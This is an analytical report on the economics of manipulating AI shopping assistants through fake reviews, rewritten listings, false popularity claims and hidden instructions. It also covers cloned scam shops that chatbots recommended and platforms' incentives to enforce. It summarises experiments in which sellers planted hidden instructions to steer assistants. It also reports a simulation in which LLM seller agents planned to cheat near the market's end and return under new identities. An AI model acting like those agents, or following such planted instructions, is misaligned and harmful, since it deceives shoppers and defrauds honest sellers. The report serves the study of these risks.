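Using a machine to write fake reviews saves sellers more money on websites that don't require a purchase. On Amazon, sellers usually pay reviewers nothing beyond the refund, so having a machine write the text saves very little. On sites that accept reviews from anyone, writing used to be most of the work. A machine can now write a hundred different reviews for almost no money, though the seller still has to create accounts that look genuine.

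Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems need trustworthy proof of purchase. This would keep the cost of fraud high, but it wouldn't stop the trade in fake reviews on Facebook, where reviewers do buy the product.

### Cloned shops

Some of the frauds that reach shoppers through assistants involve no real seller. In June 2026 the Guardian reported that ChatGPT was recommending copies of defunct shopping websites, according to Landymore's *ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams*. Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, had found the copies, which use familiar brands to steal money and bank details. They included sites impersonating the shoe brand Russell & Bromley and the homeware chain Dunelm, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results*.

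TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) notes that Ask Silver found the fake shops on the open web as well as in AI answers. ChatGPT may therefore have repeated what an ordinary search returned, without the criminals doing anything special to manipulate it. The result for the shopper is the same, except that a chatbot may recommend a fake shop instead of listing it among other links as a search engine does.

In a November study, the company Podqi measured how often this happens by asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. Landymore reports that risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. These shops impersonated real retailers, revived defunct ones or sold knockoffs. Of the answers that included a risky shop, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment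 and only 9% warned the shopper.

Podqi collected 6,795 answers, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026). That total equals 15 questions about each of 151 brands, put to three chatbots. If Podqi did divide the questions equally, about 5% of all answers recommended a risky shop. The rate is probably lower in everyday shopping, because questions about regional websites were among the most likely to produce risky shops and few ordinary shoppers ask them. Risky recommendations were most common for smaller brands, perhaps because they have fewer genuine pages to crowd out the fakes.

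A criminal who runs a cloned shop and never ships anything keeps the whole price, so he can profit from far fewer orders than a seller with a $10 margin. He also has no brand or seller account to protect. Cloned shops may therefore remain a problem even if ordinary sellers decide that manipulating assistants isn't worth it.

### When every seller manipulates

In most of these experiments, only one seller tried to manipulate the assistant. Nestaas and colleagues also had Bing and Perplexity choose among four competing products, and varied how many of them used hidden instructions. An honest seller could raise its recommendation rate by adding hidden instructions, no matter how many rivals already used them. Yet when all four sellers did so, the assistants recommended every product less often than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, accessed through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything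 after reading several competing instructions.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off when all do so. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models it mathematically. Two sellers of interchangeable products share a market worth 1 in each period. Manipulation costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one seller succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, they split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its former value, because the assistant's answers have worsened and shoppers trust them less.

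The example in the last column uses p = 0.5, c = 0.05 and β = 0.4.

| Who manipulates | A seller's expected profit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither seller | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Only he does | 1/2 + p/2 − c | 0.70 |
| Only his rival does | (1 − p)/2 | 0.25 |
| Both sellers | 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c | 0.375 |

Manipulating raises the seller's profit from 0.50 to 0.70 if the rival is honest, and from 0.25 to 0.375 if the rival manipulates. So both manipulate and earn 0.375 each, although each would earn 0.50 if both were honest.

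Two sellers who meet again and again may be able to avoid this. Suppose each stays honest until the other manipulates, and then manipulates forever. A seller who breaks the peace gains 0.20 once and loses 0.125 in every later period. Hu shows that restraint pays if:

δ ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²)

Here δ is the value the seller puts on a dollar of profit next period, compared with a dollar now. In the example, the threshold is 0.4/0.65, or about 0.62. If a period is a month, any firm that expects to stay in business should have a δ well above that.

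Sellers on a large marketplace are unlikely to show such restraint, though. A humidifier competes with dozens of others, and a seller who expects to drop the product in a few weeks cares little about later punishment. Hu also assumes that each seller can see whether the other has manipulated, but acknowledges that real sellers see only rankings and answers. This makes cheating harder to punish, especially when sellers use hidden instructions.

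Manipulation is also cheap. Hu cites computing costs of about $15, $50 and $450 for earlier experiments in manipulating AI rankings. If $10,000 of profit is at stake in each period, these costs would put c between 0.0015 and 0.045. If manipulation cost nothing, the threshold in the example would rise from 0.62 to 0.77.

In Hu's model, a partly effective defence can lead sellers to start manipulating an assistant. If manipulation succeeds 90% of the time, the threshold is 0.58, and sellers with a δ of 0.6 hold back because an all-out contest would ruin the market. If a defence cuts the success rate to 50%, the threshold rises to 0.62 and the same sellers start manipulating, because the contest is now less destructive and therefore more tempting. Cutting the success rate to 20% lowers the threshold to 0.45, and they hold back again.

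This result depends heavily on β, the damage that manipulation does to the market, which Hu assumes rather than measures. It also matters only where sellers were already restraining one another. In a crowded market where everyone already manipulates, a partial defence at least improves the answers.

A higher cost, by contrast, always makes restraint easier in the model. With a 50% success rate, raising the cost c from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers the threshold from 0.62 to 0.46. Hu therefore suggests penalising sellers for trying to manipulate an assistant, whether or not they succeed.

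## Estimating the commercial pressure on AI recommendations

Text is cheaper than fake reviews, but fake reviews also influence people, who still make most purchases without an assistant. Estimating the pressure on AI recommendations requires comparing what a seller spends on each method with what that method earns through assistants. No one seems to have published such an estimate for a real seller. The illustrative calculation below, for an imaginary product, combines the costs that He and colleagues found on Amazon in 2019 and 2020 with the responses that Allouah and colleagues measured in their mock shop in 2025.

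### A campaign of nine reviews

One example is the flimsy $25 product with a 40% gross margin. Each fake review costs the seller $19.37, and each organic sale earns them $8. The product has 45 reviews averaging 4.4 stars and sells 16 units a week, much like the products in the Facebook groups. The seller wants to reach 4.5 stars.

If n reviews average r stars, adding k five-star reviews raises the average by Δ when:

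(nr + 5k) / (n + k) = r + Δ

k = nΔ / (5 − r − Δ)

Here k is 45 × 0.1 / 0.5, or nine reviews, which cost about $174.

Now suppose an AI shopping assistant picks the product 10% of the time. If it responds to ratings as Claude Sonnet 4 did, the extra tenth of a star raises that share to 15.4%, so sales through the assistant rise by 54%. If every sale went through an assistant, the seller would gain 8.6 sales a week, worth $69.

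The gain lasts until Amazon deletes the reviews, which happened a median of 53 days, or about 7.6 weeks, after posting. Over that period the seller would earn $523 if all his sales went through assistants. Only part of them do, so he recovers his $174 once that share passes about one third. With GPT-4.1's stronger response, he gains 16.5 sales a week and the threshold is about one sixth.

The same threshold for any product is:

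threshold = (fake reviews × break-even sales per review) / (weekly sales × proportional gain × weeks)

In the example, that is (9 × 2.42) / (16 × 0.54 × 7.57), or 0.33.

Assistants currently influence perhaps 3% of purchases. At that share, the nine reviews bring in about $16 through assistants that respond as Claude Sonnet 4 does and $30 through those that respond as GPT-4.1 does, far less than the reviews cost. At 20%, which looks like the upper limit today, they would bring in $105 or $200, and would be profitable only with GPT-4.1's stronger response.

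But the same nine reviews also persuade people. Evidence from Amazon's purge of March 2020 suggests that fake reviews bring a product like this roughly five extra sales a week from ordinary shoppers. Replacing 3% of those shoppers with AI shoppers raises the gain from 5.0 sales to 5.1 if the AI shoppers respond like Claude Sonnet 4, or to 5.3 if they respond like GPT-4.1. So assistants currently add between 2% and 7% to the return on a campaign, and whether buying reviews is profitable still depends mainly on human shoppers. If assistants shaped a fifth of purchases, the gain might rise to 5.7 or 7.3 sales, adding between 15% and 46% to the return.

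That could change within a few years. Adobe found that a visit from an AI service on Cyber Monday 2026 brought in 103% more revenue than other visits, up from 35% more a year earlier. The number of such visits also rose by 91%, so revenue from AI links must have nearly tripled, unless revenue per ordinary visit changed a lot. At that pace, a 3% share would grow to about 25% in two more years. EMARKETER projects much slower growth, to 15% by 2030, which would leave the example just short of the threshold even with GPT-4.1's response.

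### Which inputs matter most

The table shows how the threshold moves when one input changes and the others stay the same. "Never" means the campaign would lose money even if every sale went through an assistant.

| Change to the example | Threshold, Claude Sonnet 4 | Threshold, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 33% | 17% |
| 10 existing reviews (2 fakes needed) | 7% | 4% |
| 167 existing reviews (34 fakes) | Never | 66% |
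| 1,000 existing reviews (200 fakes) | Never | Never |
| 65% gross margin | 13% | 7% |
| 20% gross margin | Never | 59% |
| 50 sales a week | 11% | 6% |
| 5 sales a week | Never | 56% |
| Reviews stay up for 100 days | 18% | 9% |
| Reviews stay up for 14 days | Never | 66% |

The number of existing reviews matters most. A quarter of the products in He and colleagues' sample had 10 reviews or fewer, and a quarter had 167 or more, so these rows describe ordinary products. A seller whose product has 1,000 reviews needs 200 fake ones. They cost about $3,900, which would take more than a year to recover at $69 a week. Products with many reviews usually sell more, which partly offsets the higher cost. The margin matters second most, and the choice between these two models changes the threshold by a factor of about two.

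Rounding can make a campaign far cheaper. Suppose the 45 reviews total 200 stars, an average of 4.44. A shop that displays one decimal place shows 4.4. One more five-star review raises the average to 4.46, which the shop shows as 4.5. If the assistant sees only the rounded figure, the seller gets the whole effect for $19, and the threshold falls to 4% with Claude Sonnet 4's response and 2% with GPT-4.1's. A seller who works out his exact average can wait until one more review would raise the displayed rating, and would then be close to breaking even on AI shoppers today.

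The example also leaves out two smaller effects, which roughly cancel out. First, the nine extra reviews raise the review count as well as the rating, and AI shoppers also favor products with more reviews. Counting this lowers the Claude Sonnet 4 threshold from 33% to 28%. Second, honest reviews gradually dilute the fake ones. A product that collected 45 reviews in its first five months gets about two a week, and if these also average 4.4 stars, the advantage shrinks from 0.10 stars to 0.08 by the 53rd day. On its own, this raises the threshold from 33% to 39%.

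### Text as a substitute for fake reviews

A rewritten description has almost no such threshold. One rewrite in ACES raised selection share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. From a starting share of 10%, that would be worth $35 or $72 a week if every sale went through an assistant, and $1 or $2 a week if 3% of sales did. The seller may have spent about $5 on model queries, though this is a guess and probably too high. Even at 3%, he would recover that in about five weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 or two and a half with GPT-4.1, and a truthful description would not be deleted after 53 days.

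The seller's time costs more than the queries. If he spends an hour on the rewrite and values that hour at $20, he needs several months to recover the cost at a 3% share. But the typical seller in the Facebook sample had about eight products and could reuse most of what he learned on the first, which he can't do with a fake review.

A false popularity claim costs just as little to write. On GPT-4o, the claim of 10,000 customers had a price-equivalent of 12.9%, or about $3.20 on a $25 product. After Amazon's 8% cut, a seller who raised the price by that amount would earn almost $11 per sale instead of $8. The strongest claim, of 100,000 customers, was worth about $5.35 on GPT-4o and $2 on Claude Sonnet.

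The seller can't easily collect this money by raising his price, because people shopping without an assistant would see the higher price too. As long as 97% of his sales come without an assistant, he would probably do better to keep his price and take the extra sales. A price-equivalent measures how strong a claim is, but a seller can turn it into a markup only where assistants make most of the purchases or the shop can charge assistants a different price.

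A seller may not have to lie to influence an AI's recommendations. Buecheler and colleagues had a model write twelve truthful versions of one description that included a popularity claim and a scarcity claim. Across these versions, the price-equivalent on GPT-4o ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%, a difference of about $1.40 on a $25 product. They also tested popularity, authority and scarcity claims together and found no sign that one weakened or strengthened another. A seller could therefore combine several claims in one listing, although the test covered only six product pairs and could have missed a moderate interaction.

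Sellers will probably keep buying fake reviews even if they can tune their listings to AI models, at least while most shoppers are human. A higher rating works on both people and models, whereas text tuned to a model may do little for people. The two methods may also reinforce each other. In the ACES formula, an extra tenth of a star raises a product's share with GPT-4.1 from 10.0% to 20.3%, a gain of 10.3 points. If a rewrite has already raised the share to 15.6%, the same tenth of a star raises it to 29.8%, a gain of 14.2 points. No one has tested the combination, but the formula implies that a seller with a well-tuned listing has more reason to buy reviews.

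Text should spread first because it is cheap, and its advantage should shrink as rivals copy it. Ratings are harder to copy because each review costs money. Assistants may also learn to give less weight to what sellers write about themselves, while a paid review that passes for a customer's opinion keeps its value. Sellers would have more reason to give up fake reviews if shops became much better at removing them.

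### When punishment deters

A seller who risks punishment has to weigh it against his gain. Let G be his weekly gain, T the number of weeks before anyone stops him, C his cost, p the probability of punishment and L what the punishment costs him. A seller who cares only about money refrains when:

G × T − C < p × L

The example product earns $128 a week, so losing its listing for eight weeks would cost the seller about $1,000. If he buys nine reviews and keeps them up for 53 days, he clears about $135 from their combined effect on people and assistants, assuming assistants shape 3% of sales. A 14% chance of losing the listing would therefore deter him. If assistants shaped 20% of sales and responded as GPT-4.1 did, he would clear $268, and deterring him would take a 27% chance of losing the listing.

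For text, suppose a false claim or hidden instruction works as well as the average rewrite in ACES and stays up for a year. At a 3% share, the seller's profit is about $49 or $108, depending on the model, so a 5% or 11% chance of the same penalty would cancel that profit. At a 20% share, the profit is $354 or $746, and the required chance rises to 35% or 75%.

Faster removal reduces T, which can deter fake reviews without any punishment. At today's assistant share, the nine reviews take a little over four weeks to pay for themselves, so a shop that deleted them within a month would make the campaign unprofitable. A $5 text also takes a few weeks to pay for itself at a 3% share. At 20%, it takes less than a week, and the seller can replace a deleted text with a slightly different version the next day for almost nothing. As assistants spread, removal alone will therefore deter false text less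 effectively than fake reviews.

The penalty L is also limited, because a seller who can reopen under another name loses only the old listing's reviews and the cost of a new account. *Agent Bazaar* (2026), which studies simulated markets run by language models, points out that manipulating a reputation is rational when new identities cost little, as they do for language models. A seller who is about to drop the product loses even less.

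Language models acting as sellers seem to notice such opportunities. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) had models run shops in a simulated market where buyers could judge sellers only by reputation, and probed what the models intended to do. All the sellers planned to cheat as the market approached its end, when a bad reputation could no longer hurt them. About 63% showed signs of planning to return under a new identity. These are intentions in a simulation, and human sellers are also constrained by friends, conscience and limited time. But if more sellers leave their listings to agents, enforcement that depends on sellers' concern for their future reputations may weaken.

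### Why the estimate may be too high

An assistant that reads a few complaints about leaks may not recommend a 4.5-star humidifier, even if its rating compares well with others. The ACES shop didn't show such complaints. Buecheler and colleagues also warn that their two-product tests measure susceptibility under clean conditions and don't predict what happens in a live shop, where claims compete with search results and reviews.

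Shoppers may also ignore the recommendation. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. If shoppers follow the assistant's choice half the time, the thresholds in the example double to about two thirds and one third.

A third problem is that models change. The Gemini update during the ACES experiments moved one product's selection share by far more than a tenth-of-a-star increase in rating would. Planted content is just as vulnerable to such changes. *Reddit's ChatGPT Search citations fell 86% in four days* (Search Engine Land, 2026) described a drop that would have wiped out most of the value of a forum campaign within a week. A seller who expects such changes should assume a shorter T, especially for expensive work.

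Suppose rivals with half of the remaining sales also buy an extra tenth of a star. With Claude Sonnet 4's response, the example seller's share then rises from 10% to only 12.1%, so he earns much less than he hoped. But if he stays honest while they cheat, his share falls to 7.8%. Buying the reviews still gains him 4.3 percentage points, and his threshold rises only from 33% to about 41%, so he keeps most of his incentive to cheat.

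### Why the estimate may be too low

The ACES formula averages over products that differ in brand, features and price. When listings were otherwise identical, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the one with an extra tenth of a star 71% of the time and GPT-4.1 chose it 85% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. At those rates, the nine reviews would pay for themselves if only 3% to 4% of purchases went through assistants, which is about today's level. Unbranded humidifiers from the same few factories may be nearly this similar.

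The estimate also ignores search position. Fake reviews tend to improve a product's position for longer than they raise its sales, and with Claude Sonnet 4, moving to the top row is worth more than the extra tenth of a star.

The 53-day limit is probably too strict, because it is the median for only those reviews that Amazon eventually deleted. The mean was over 100 days, and more than half of the reviews on these products stayed up throughout the study. Some of those were honest, but a seller can reasonably expect at least a few of his nine reviews to survive.

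Price has little effect on the threshold for reviews, but it matters when a seller's cost is fixed. The seller of a $250 appliance with the same percentage margin and weekly unit sales as the $25 product earns ten times as much from the same rewritten sentence. AI agents' orders for physical goods averaged $249 on Forter's network this season, so sellers of such goods probably already have a stronger incentive to tune their text than the $25 example suggests.

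### What companies spend on GEO

Companies' spending on GEO offers a rough check on these figures. *GEO Services Cost* (Moraru, 2026) reports that agencies charge between $10,000 and more than $50,000 a month, and that tools that track how often assistants mention a brand cost from $29 to over $1,000. Similarweb, which sells such tools, says small businesses typically budget $1,500 to $3,000 a month for an agency. That range seems to cover search optimisation in general, but the company also lists AI-specific projects at $2,000 to $5,000 each.

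The seller of the $25 product can't afford any of these agencies, because his monthly profit on it is about $555. At a 3% assistant-mediated share, an average rewrite adds $4 to $9 a month. That doesn't cover the cheapest tracking tool, though the gain across eight such products might just cover it. A company would need a monthly profit of roughly $600,000 to $1.2 million before the fee for the same average percentage gain to cover an agency fee of $10,000 a month. Small sellers will therefore do the work themselves with a chatbot, and the agencies' customers will mostly be larger brands.

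Digiday cites a survey by the agency Scribewise in which 55% of 205 US marketing managers and executives had budgeted for generative engine optimization (GEO). One search executive recommended a pilot budget of 1.5 to 2 times what a client already spends on search. According to *Global report shows marketers ready to spend big on visibility* (Kitson, 2026), 75% of the more than 800 senior marketers surveyed by the research firm Kantar want to invest more in visibility within assistants by 2027. In the same study, 32% of consumers used assistants to research brands and products, and 23% trusted the recommendations.

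Investors expect the market to last. Forrester's *AEO Will Be Won With Solutions That Provide Intelligence, Orchestration, And Outcomes* lists Adobe's purchase of Semrush for about $1.9 billion, Sitecore's purchase of Scrunch for about $225 million, and a valuation of more than $1 billion for Profound. AEO, or answer engine optimisation, is another name for GEO. These sums reflect hopes for future software sales, and much of Semrush's business is ordinary search optimisation.

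Spending is weak evidence that GEO works. Conductor, which sells GEO software, surveyed more than 250 digital leaders at large companies and found that 97% reported a positive impact in 2025, while 94% planned to spend more in 2026. But Forrester notes that no tool can yet reliably measure how a higher citation rate affected sales. Conductor's respondents may have counted mentions and clicks as impact or been defending their budgets. The executive who recommended the large pilot budgets also told Digiday that the field lacks a "clear ROI" (return on investment).

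Some GEO spending helps shoppers as well as the company, such as correcting product data or making pages readable to agents, so GEO spending doesn't measure manipulation either. But some of the money seems to make content worse. In *49% of marketers plan to deprioritize SEO, Typeface survey finds*, Rijo (2026) reports that 62% of more than 500 American and British marketing leaders say brands trade content quality for AI citations, and that many use tactics they consider overhyped. They may still pay for these tactics because competitors do, or because ignoring a new channel looks more expensive than the fee. If so, companies will put more pressure on AI recommendations than today's returns justify.

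## Who loses from manipulation, and what platforms gain by stopping it

Sellers who buy fake reviews often profit from them, but shoppers don't necessarily lose. If sellers of good products bought more fake reviews than sellers of bad ones, a high rating would still indicate a good product, and shoppers and AI assistants that followed ratings would choose well. A marketplace would then have little reason to stop fake reviews.

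### When fake reviews could be harmless

In Dellarocas's model, sellers of good products buy the most fake reviews when demand is convex in the rating, meaning each extra tenth of a star adds more sales than the last. Suppose a mediocre humidifier has honestly earned 4.0 stars and a good one 4.5. If going from 4.0 to 4.1 brings in two more sales a week, and going from 4.5 to 4.6 brings in five, the maker of the good humidifier will buy more fake reviews. Both ratings end up too high, but the better product still has the higher one. Shoppers who know that everyone inflates their ratings can mark them all down a little and choose as well as before.

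Gandhi and colleagues think demand on Amazon may well be convex, since ratings also influence search results. Sterner (2026) describes a related argument about new products in the survey *Biases in online reputation systems*. A few early reviews can win a good product its first customers, whose honest praise then attracts more. A bad product also gets first customers, but their complaints may end its sales before the seller recovers his costs.

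The Amazon data contradict both arguments. After a fake review campaign, one-star reviews rose most sharply for young products and those with few reviews. These products should have kept their ratings best if sellers were using fake reviews to launch good products.

Gandhi and colleagues also estimated quality, defined as the probability that a genuine buyer has a five-star experience. After removing the reviews they judged to be fake, they estimated it at 41% for the average product that bought reviews and 64% for the average product that didn't. Both figures look low for products that display about 4.3 stars, and any honest five-star reviews mislabelled as fake would lower the 41% figure. Even so, the gap is wide, and Dellarocas's argument depends on the products that buy reviews being the better ones.

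Products that bought fake reviews also had a stronger incentive to buy them than honest products did. In the simulations, most of these products would recover the cost of their first fake review within a few quarters, while only about half of the honest products would do so in two years. Honest products generally already had better ratings and more reviews, so one more five-star review changed little. Some of the actual purchases probably lost money, because many fake reviews don't stay up for a few quarters.

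Li, Tadelis and Zhou (2020) studied a scheme on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace, in which sellers openly rewarded buyers for reviewing. High-quality sellers chose to join, and the market worked better as a result. When sellers must reward every reviewer, whether the review is good or bad, a seller whose humidifier pleases eight buyers in ten pays for eight good reviews and two bad ones. A seller who pleases only four in ten pays for six bad reviews, so he does better to stay out, and shoppers can infer something about quality from the offer. Sellers in the Facebook groups pay only for five-star reviews, so either seller would get ten of them for ten refunds.

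### Convex demand among AI shoppers

The formula that describes AI shoppers' choices in ACES, the mock shop, has the shape that Dellarocas requires. If P is a product's selection share and β is the model's coefficient on the rating, then a small increase in the rating raises the share at a rate of:

β × P × (1 − P)

This rate grows until P reaches one half and then shrinks. At most one of the eight listings on a page can receive more than half of the choices, so demand is convex for nearly all of them. The table shows the value of an extra tenth of a star, calculated with Claude Sonnet 4's coefficient.

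| Selection share before | Selection share after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.9% | 2.9 |
| 10% | 15.4% | 5.4 |
| 20% | 29.0% | 9.0 |
| 40% | 52.1% | 12.1 |
| 60% | 71.0% | 11.0 |
| 80% | 86.7% | 6.7 |

A product that AI shoppers already like therefore gains more from the same improvement, but the improvement also costs more when the product's rating is already high, because it takes more fake reviews. A product with 45 reviews needs five fake ones to go from 4.0 stars to 4.1, about 11 to go from 4.5 to 4.6, and 45 to go from 4.8 to 4.9.

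The return on fake reviews also depends on the seller's margin. Suppose the flimsy $25 product from the break-even example has 4.0 stars, the solid one has 4.5, and Claude Sonnet 4 would otherwise choose them equally often. If the solid product's selection share is 15.4%, the formula gives the flimsy one 1.5%. Because the response is convex, each $100 spent on fake reviews raises the solid product's share by about 2.7 percentage points and the flimsy one's by only about 1.0. But the flimsy product, though cheaper, earns $8 on each sale and the solid one only $3, so the two sellers get almost the same return.

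Human demand has the same general shape in Gandhi and colleagues' model, yet sellers of worse products still bought the reviews. Dellarocas's argument also depends on readers adjusting for inflated ratings, and no one has shown that AI shoppers do this. With AI shoppers, convexity may do more harm than good, because a seller who buys a tenth of a star and rises from 10% to 15.4% would gain another 7.5 points from the next tenth, making a second purchase more tempting.

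### An experiment on what shoppers lose

*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) measured the harm in an experiment with 10,000 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant chose a category (dash-cams, headphones or cordless vacuum cleaners), browsed five equally priced products on an imitation of Amazon and picked one, with a chance of receiving it free. Which?, the British consumer organisation that funded the research, had rated one of the five a "Best Buy" and another a "Don't Buy", but participants didn't see those labels.

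The researchers assigned participants at random to six groups:

1. The first group saw only informative reviews.
2. The second saw inflated star ratings for the Don't Buy product.
3. The third saw the inflated stars and fake, gushing written reviews.
4. The fourth saw the inflated stars and sloppy fakes, in which a reviewer might admit to being paid or describe the wrong product.
5. The fifth saw what the third group saw, plus an endorsement of the Don't Buy product by the platform.
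6. The sixth saw what the fifth group saw, plus a warning about fake reviews with tips on spotting them.

Inflated star ratings alone raised the share of people choosing the Don't Buy product by 5.8 percentage points, or 55%. Fake written reviews added about six more points, so the product's share roughly doubled overall. They also lowered the Best Buy product's share by 3.6 points.

The sloppy fakes worked about as well as the careful ones, perhaps because many people didn't read them. An assistant that reads every review should at least catch a reviewer who admits to being paid. People may be better at spotting fakes than this result suggests. In a similar experiment by Alma Economics, which Sterner describes, obvious fakes put participants off and only subtle ones worked. But those participants had no product to win, so they had less reason to choose as they would in a shop.

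To measure what these mistakes cost shoppers, Akesson and colleagues gave 1,000 other people full and accurate information about the products and measured how much they would pay for each. Someone who would value the good headphones at $30 and the bad ones at $10 loses $20 by being misled into buying the bad ones. On average, inflated star ratings and fake written reviews together cost participants about 12 cents per dollar spent, with the written reviews accounting for seven of those cents.

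Twelve cents is too high for an average purchase on Amazon, because every participant in the affected groups saw a bad product with fake reviews and had to choose one of the products on the page. The fake reviews also inflated ratings more than usual. One extra star raised demand for the Don't Buy product by 38%, so a 55% rise in demand implies that the experiment inflated its rating by around 1.4 stars, about twice the average inflation that Gandhi and colleagues estimate on Amazon.

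Frequent online shoppers were more affected than others and spent less time on the task. People who distrusted reviews lost 8 cents per dollar, compared with 13 cents for people who trusted them. The warning cut the share choosing the Don't Buy product by 23% and removed about 44% of the loss, but it moved people to mediocre products and did not change the share choosing the Best Buy.

A warning might also work less well once sellers adapt to it. *Fake reviews and naive consumers* (Knapp, 2026) models a market where some shoppers take reviews at face value and others allow for fakes. As more shoppers become wary, fake reviewers write more moderate praise to stay believable. This deceives the remaining trusting shoppers less, but wary shoppers are worse off because they can no longer rely on moderate reviews either. The fakes in Akesson and colleagues' experiment were the same whether or not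 participants saw the warning, so the 44% doesn't account for sellers adapting.

### Misinformation and mistrust

When fake reviews spread, sellers also change their prices and shoppers change how much they trust ratings. Gandhi and colleagues included both responses in a model that separates misinformation, in which a fake rating deceives someone into buying a worse product, from mistrust, the general suspicion that follows. Mistrust also hurts products without fake reviews.

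If both rating and quality run from 0 to 1, a shopper who allows for fake reviews expects:

quality = (chance of fakes × quality if the reviews are fake) + (chance of no fakes × rating)

Suppose a shopper sees a humidifier rated 0.9 and thinks there is a 40% chance that its seller bought reviews, in which case she would expect a quality of 0.5. Her estimate is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.74. She would lower her estimate just as much for an honest seller's humidifier with the same rating, so he can no longer charge much extra for quality. He cuts his price to compete with worse products, which helps his customers.

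The researchers showed 401 people real product pages and asked how likely each seller was to have bought fake reviews. The average answer was 42% for sellers who had and 39% for sellers who hadn't. In a follow-up with 100 people who could open the reviews, those who did answered 35.2% and 34.8%, so reading the reviews didn't help them tell the two groups of sellers apart.

The payment scheme was flawed because participants could expect to earn more by misreporting their beliefs. A participant who answered 40% earned 40 cents if the seller had bought reviews and 60 cents if not. Someone who truly believed 40% would therefore earn 52 cents on average by saying so, but 60 cents by answering 0%. Most participants evidently didn't work this out, but their answers may still not measure their beliefs exactly.

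In the simulations, prices, ratings, beliefs, search positions and the arrival of honest reviews could all change. With prices held fixed and misinformation as the only effect, sellers who bought reviews sold 31% more units. About two thirds of that increase came from honest rivals, and the rest came from people who would otherwise have bought none of the products. Each extra purchase cost shoppers about $5.70, or nearly a fifth of the price. By a rough calculation, participants in Akesson and colleagues' study lost nearly the whole price when fake reviews misled them, which is another reason their estimate is so much larger.

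With prices fixed, mistrust alone cost shoppers an average of only one cent, because they mostly switched to products they liked almost as much. Once sellers cut their prices, shoppers were three cents better off. That small gain is uncertain, because in the 2025 version Gandhi and colleagues say only that price competition largely offsets the harm from mistrust.

The December 2024 draft puts the total loss per shopper at 24 cents in its introduction but 15 cents in its results. Dividing its loss across all shoppers by the number of units sold gives 21 cents. All three averages are at most about 1% of the median price. Most of the loss falls on the shoppers whom fake reviews persuaded. A shopper who would have bought the flimsy humidifier anyway loses only the seller's markup, and one who buys from an honest seller saves a few cents.

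Honest sellers lose more from fake reviews than shoppers. Across the products in the draft's simulation, fake reviews cost honest sellers about $4.3 million in profit and shoppers about $1.1 million. The sellers who bought reviews gained about $3.7 million, apparently before subtracting what they paid for the reviews. In the 2025 version, honest sellers' unit sales fall by 4.4%, according to UCLA Anderson Review. These losses give honest sellers a stronger reason than shoppers to press for enforcement, but also a reason to start cheating.

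### What Amazon would gain from enforcement

Amazon takes a share of each sale, whether or not the seller is honest. The table uses simulations from the December 2024 draft to compare three changes with the current situation, in which some reviews are fake and shoppers are suspicious of reviews.

| Change | Amazon's commissions | Shoppers' welfare | Honest sellers' profits | Profits of sellers who bought reviews |
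|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon removes all fakes and shoppers regain trust | +1.0% | +0.7% | +5.2% | −21.7% |
| Amazon removes all fakes but shoppers stay suspicious | −0.8% | +0.8% | +3.3% | −24.4% |
| The fakes remain but shoppers trust all ratings | +1.7% | −0.1% | +1.8% | +2.0% |

Amazon does worst if it removes fake reviews quietly, which is how it currently removes them, according to UCLA Anderson Review. It loses the sales that inflated ratings brought in, and shoppers who still distrust ratings don't spend more to make up for the loss. Amazon would profit most if shoppers believed it had removed the fakes when it hadn't. Gandhi and colleagues doubt that this could last, because people would eventually notice that highly rated products disappoint them.

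The first row conflicts with the draft's text, which says that Amazon would lose a little revenue by removing all fake reviews and ending mistrust. The 2025 version agrees with the table, concluding that fake reviews "ultimately harm the platform". Whether Amazon gains or loses, the amount is around 1% of commissions, so it has little financial reason to act, and none if shoppers don't notice the change.

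Yelp and TripAdvisor sometimes post public alerts naming businesses they have caught manipulating reviews. *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform* (2026) finds that consumers penalise the named business, while the platform's reputation improves. A platform can therefore gain from publicising its enforcement, although an alert also reminds consumers that fake reviews exist.

The simulation counts only commissions, but Amazon has other income at stake. Amazon keeps its cut when a paid reviewer buys the product, between $2 and $3.75 on a $25 item. Sellers who recruit reviewers also tend to buy more sponsored listings during a campaign. Together with the cost of enforcement, this income weakens Amazon's reason to act against fake reviews.

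However, fake reviews also slowly erode trust, and that loss is harder to measure. On JD.com, another Chinese marketplace, fake reviews raised sales at first, but trust in the ratings declined as shoppers recognised the deception, according to research by Xia and colleagues that Sterner describes. Gandhi and colleagues' model fixes shoppers' level of suspicion in advance, so it can't show how many would leave Amazon over several years. It also doesn't measure whether fake reviews help good new sellers enter the market.

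### What assistant providers stand to gain

A retailer that runs its own assistant, as Amazon does with Rufus, has much the same incentives there as in its marketplace. It earns its commission whichever humidifier the assistant recommends, and may also earn advertising money from the sellers. If the assistant takes ratings at face value, it behaves like the trusting shoppers in the last row of the table, where Amazon earns the most and shoppers do worst. This could happen without anyone at Amazon intending it, if the company left the assistant as credulous as the models in ACES seem to be.

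AI-written review summaries could add to the problem. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, which uses data on Amazon products, argues that these summaries give too much weight to the sentiments in fake reviews. A shopper who reads only the summary would then get a more distorted picture than one who reads all the reviews.

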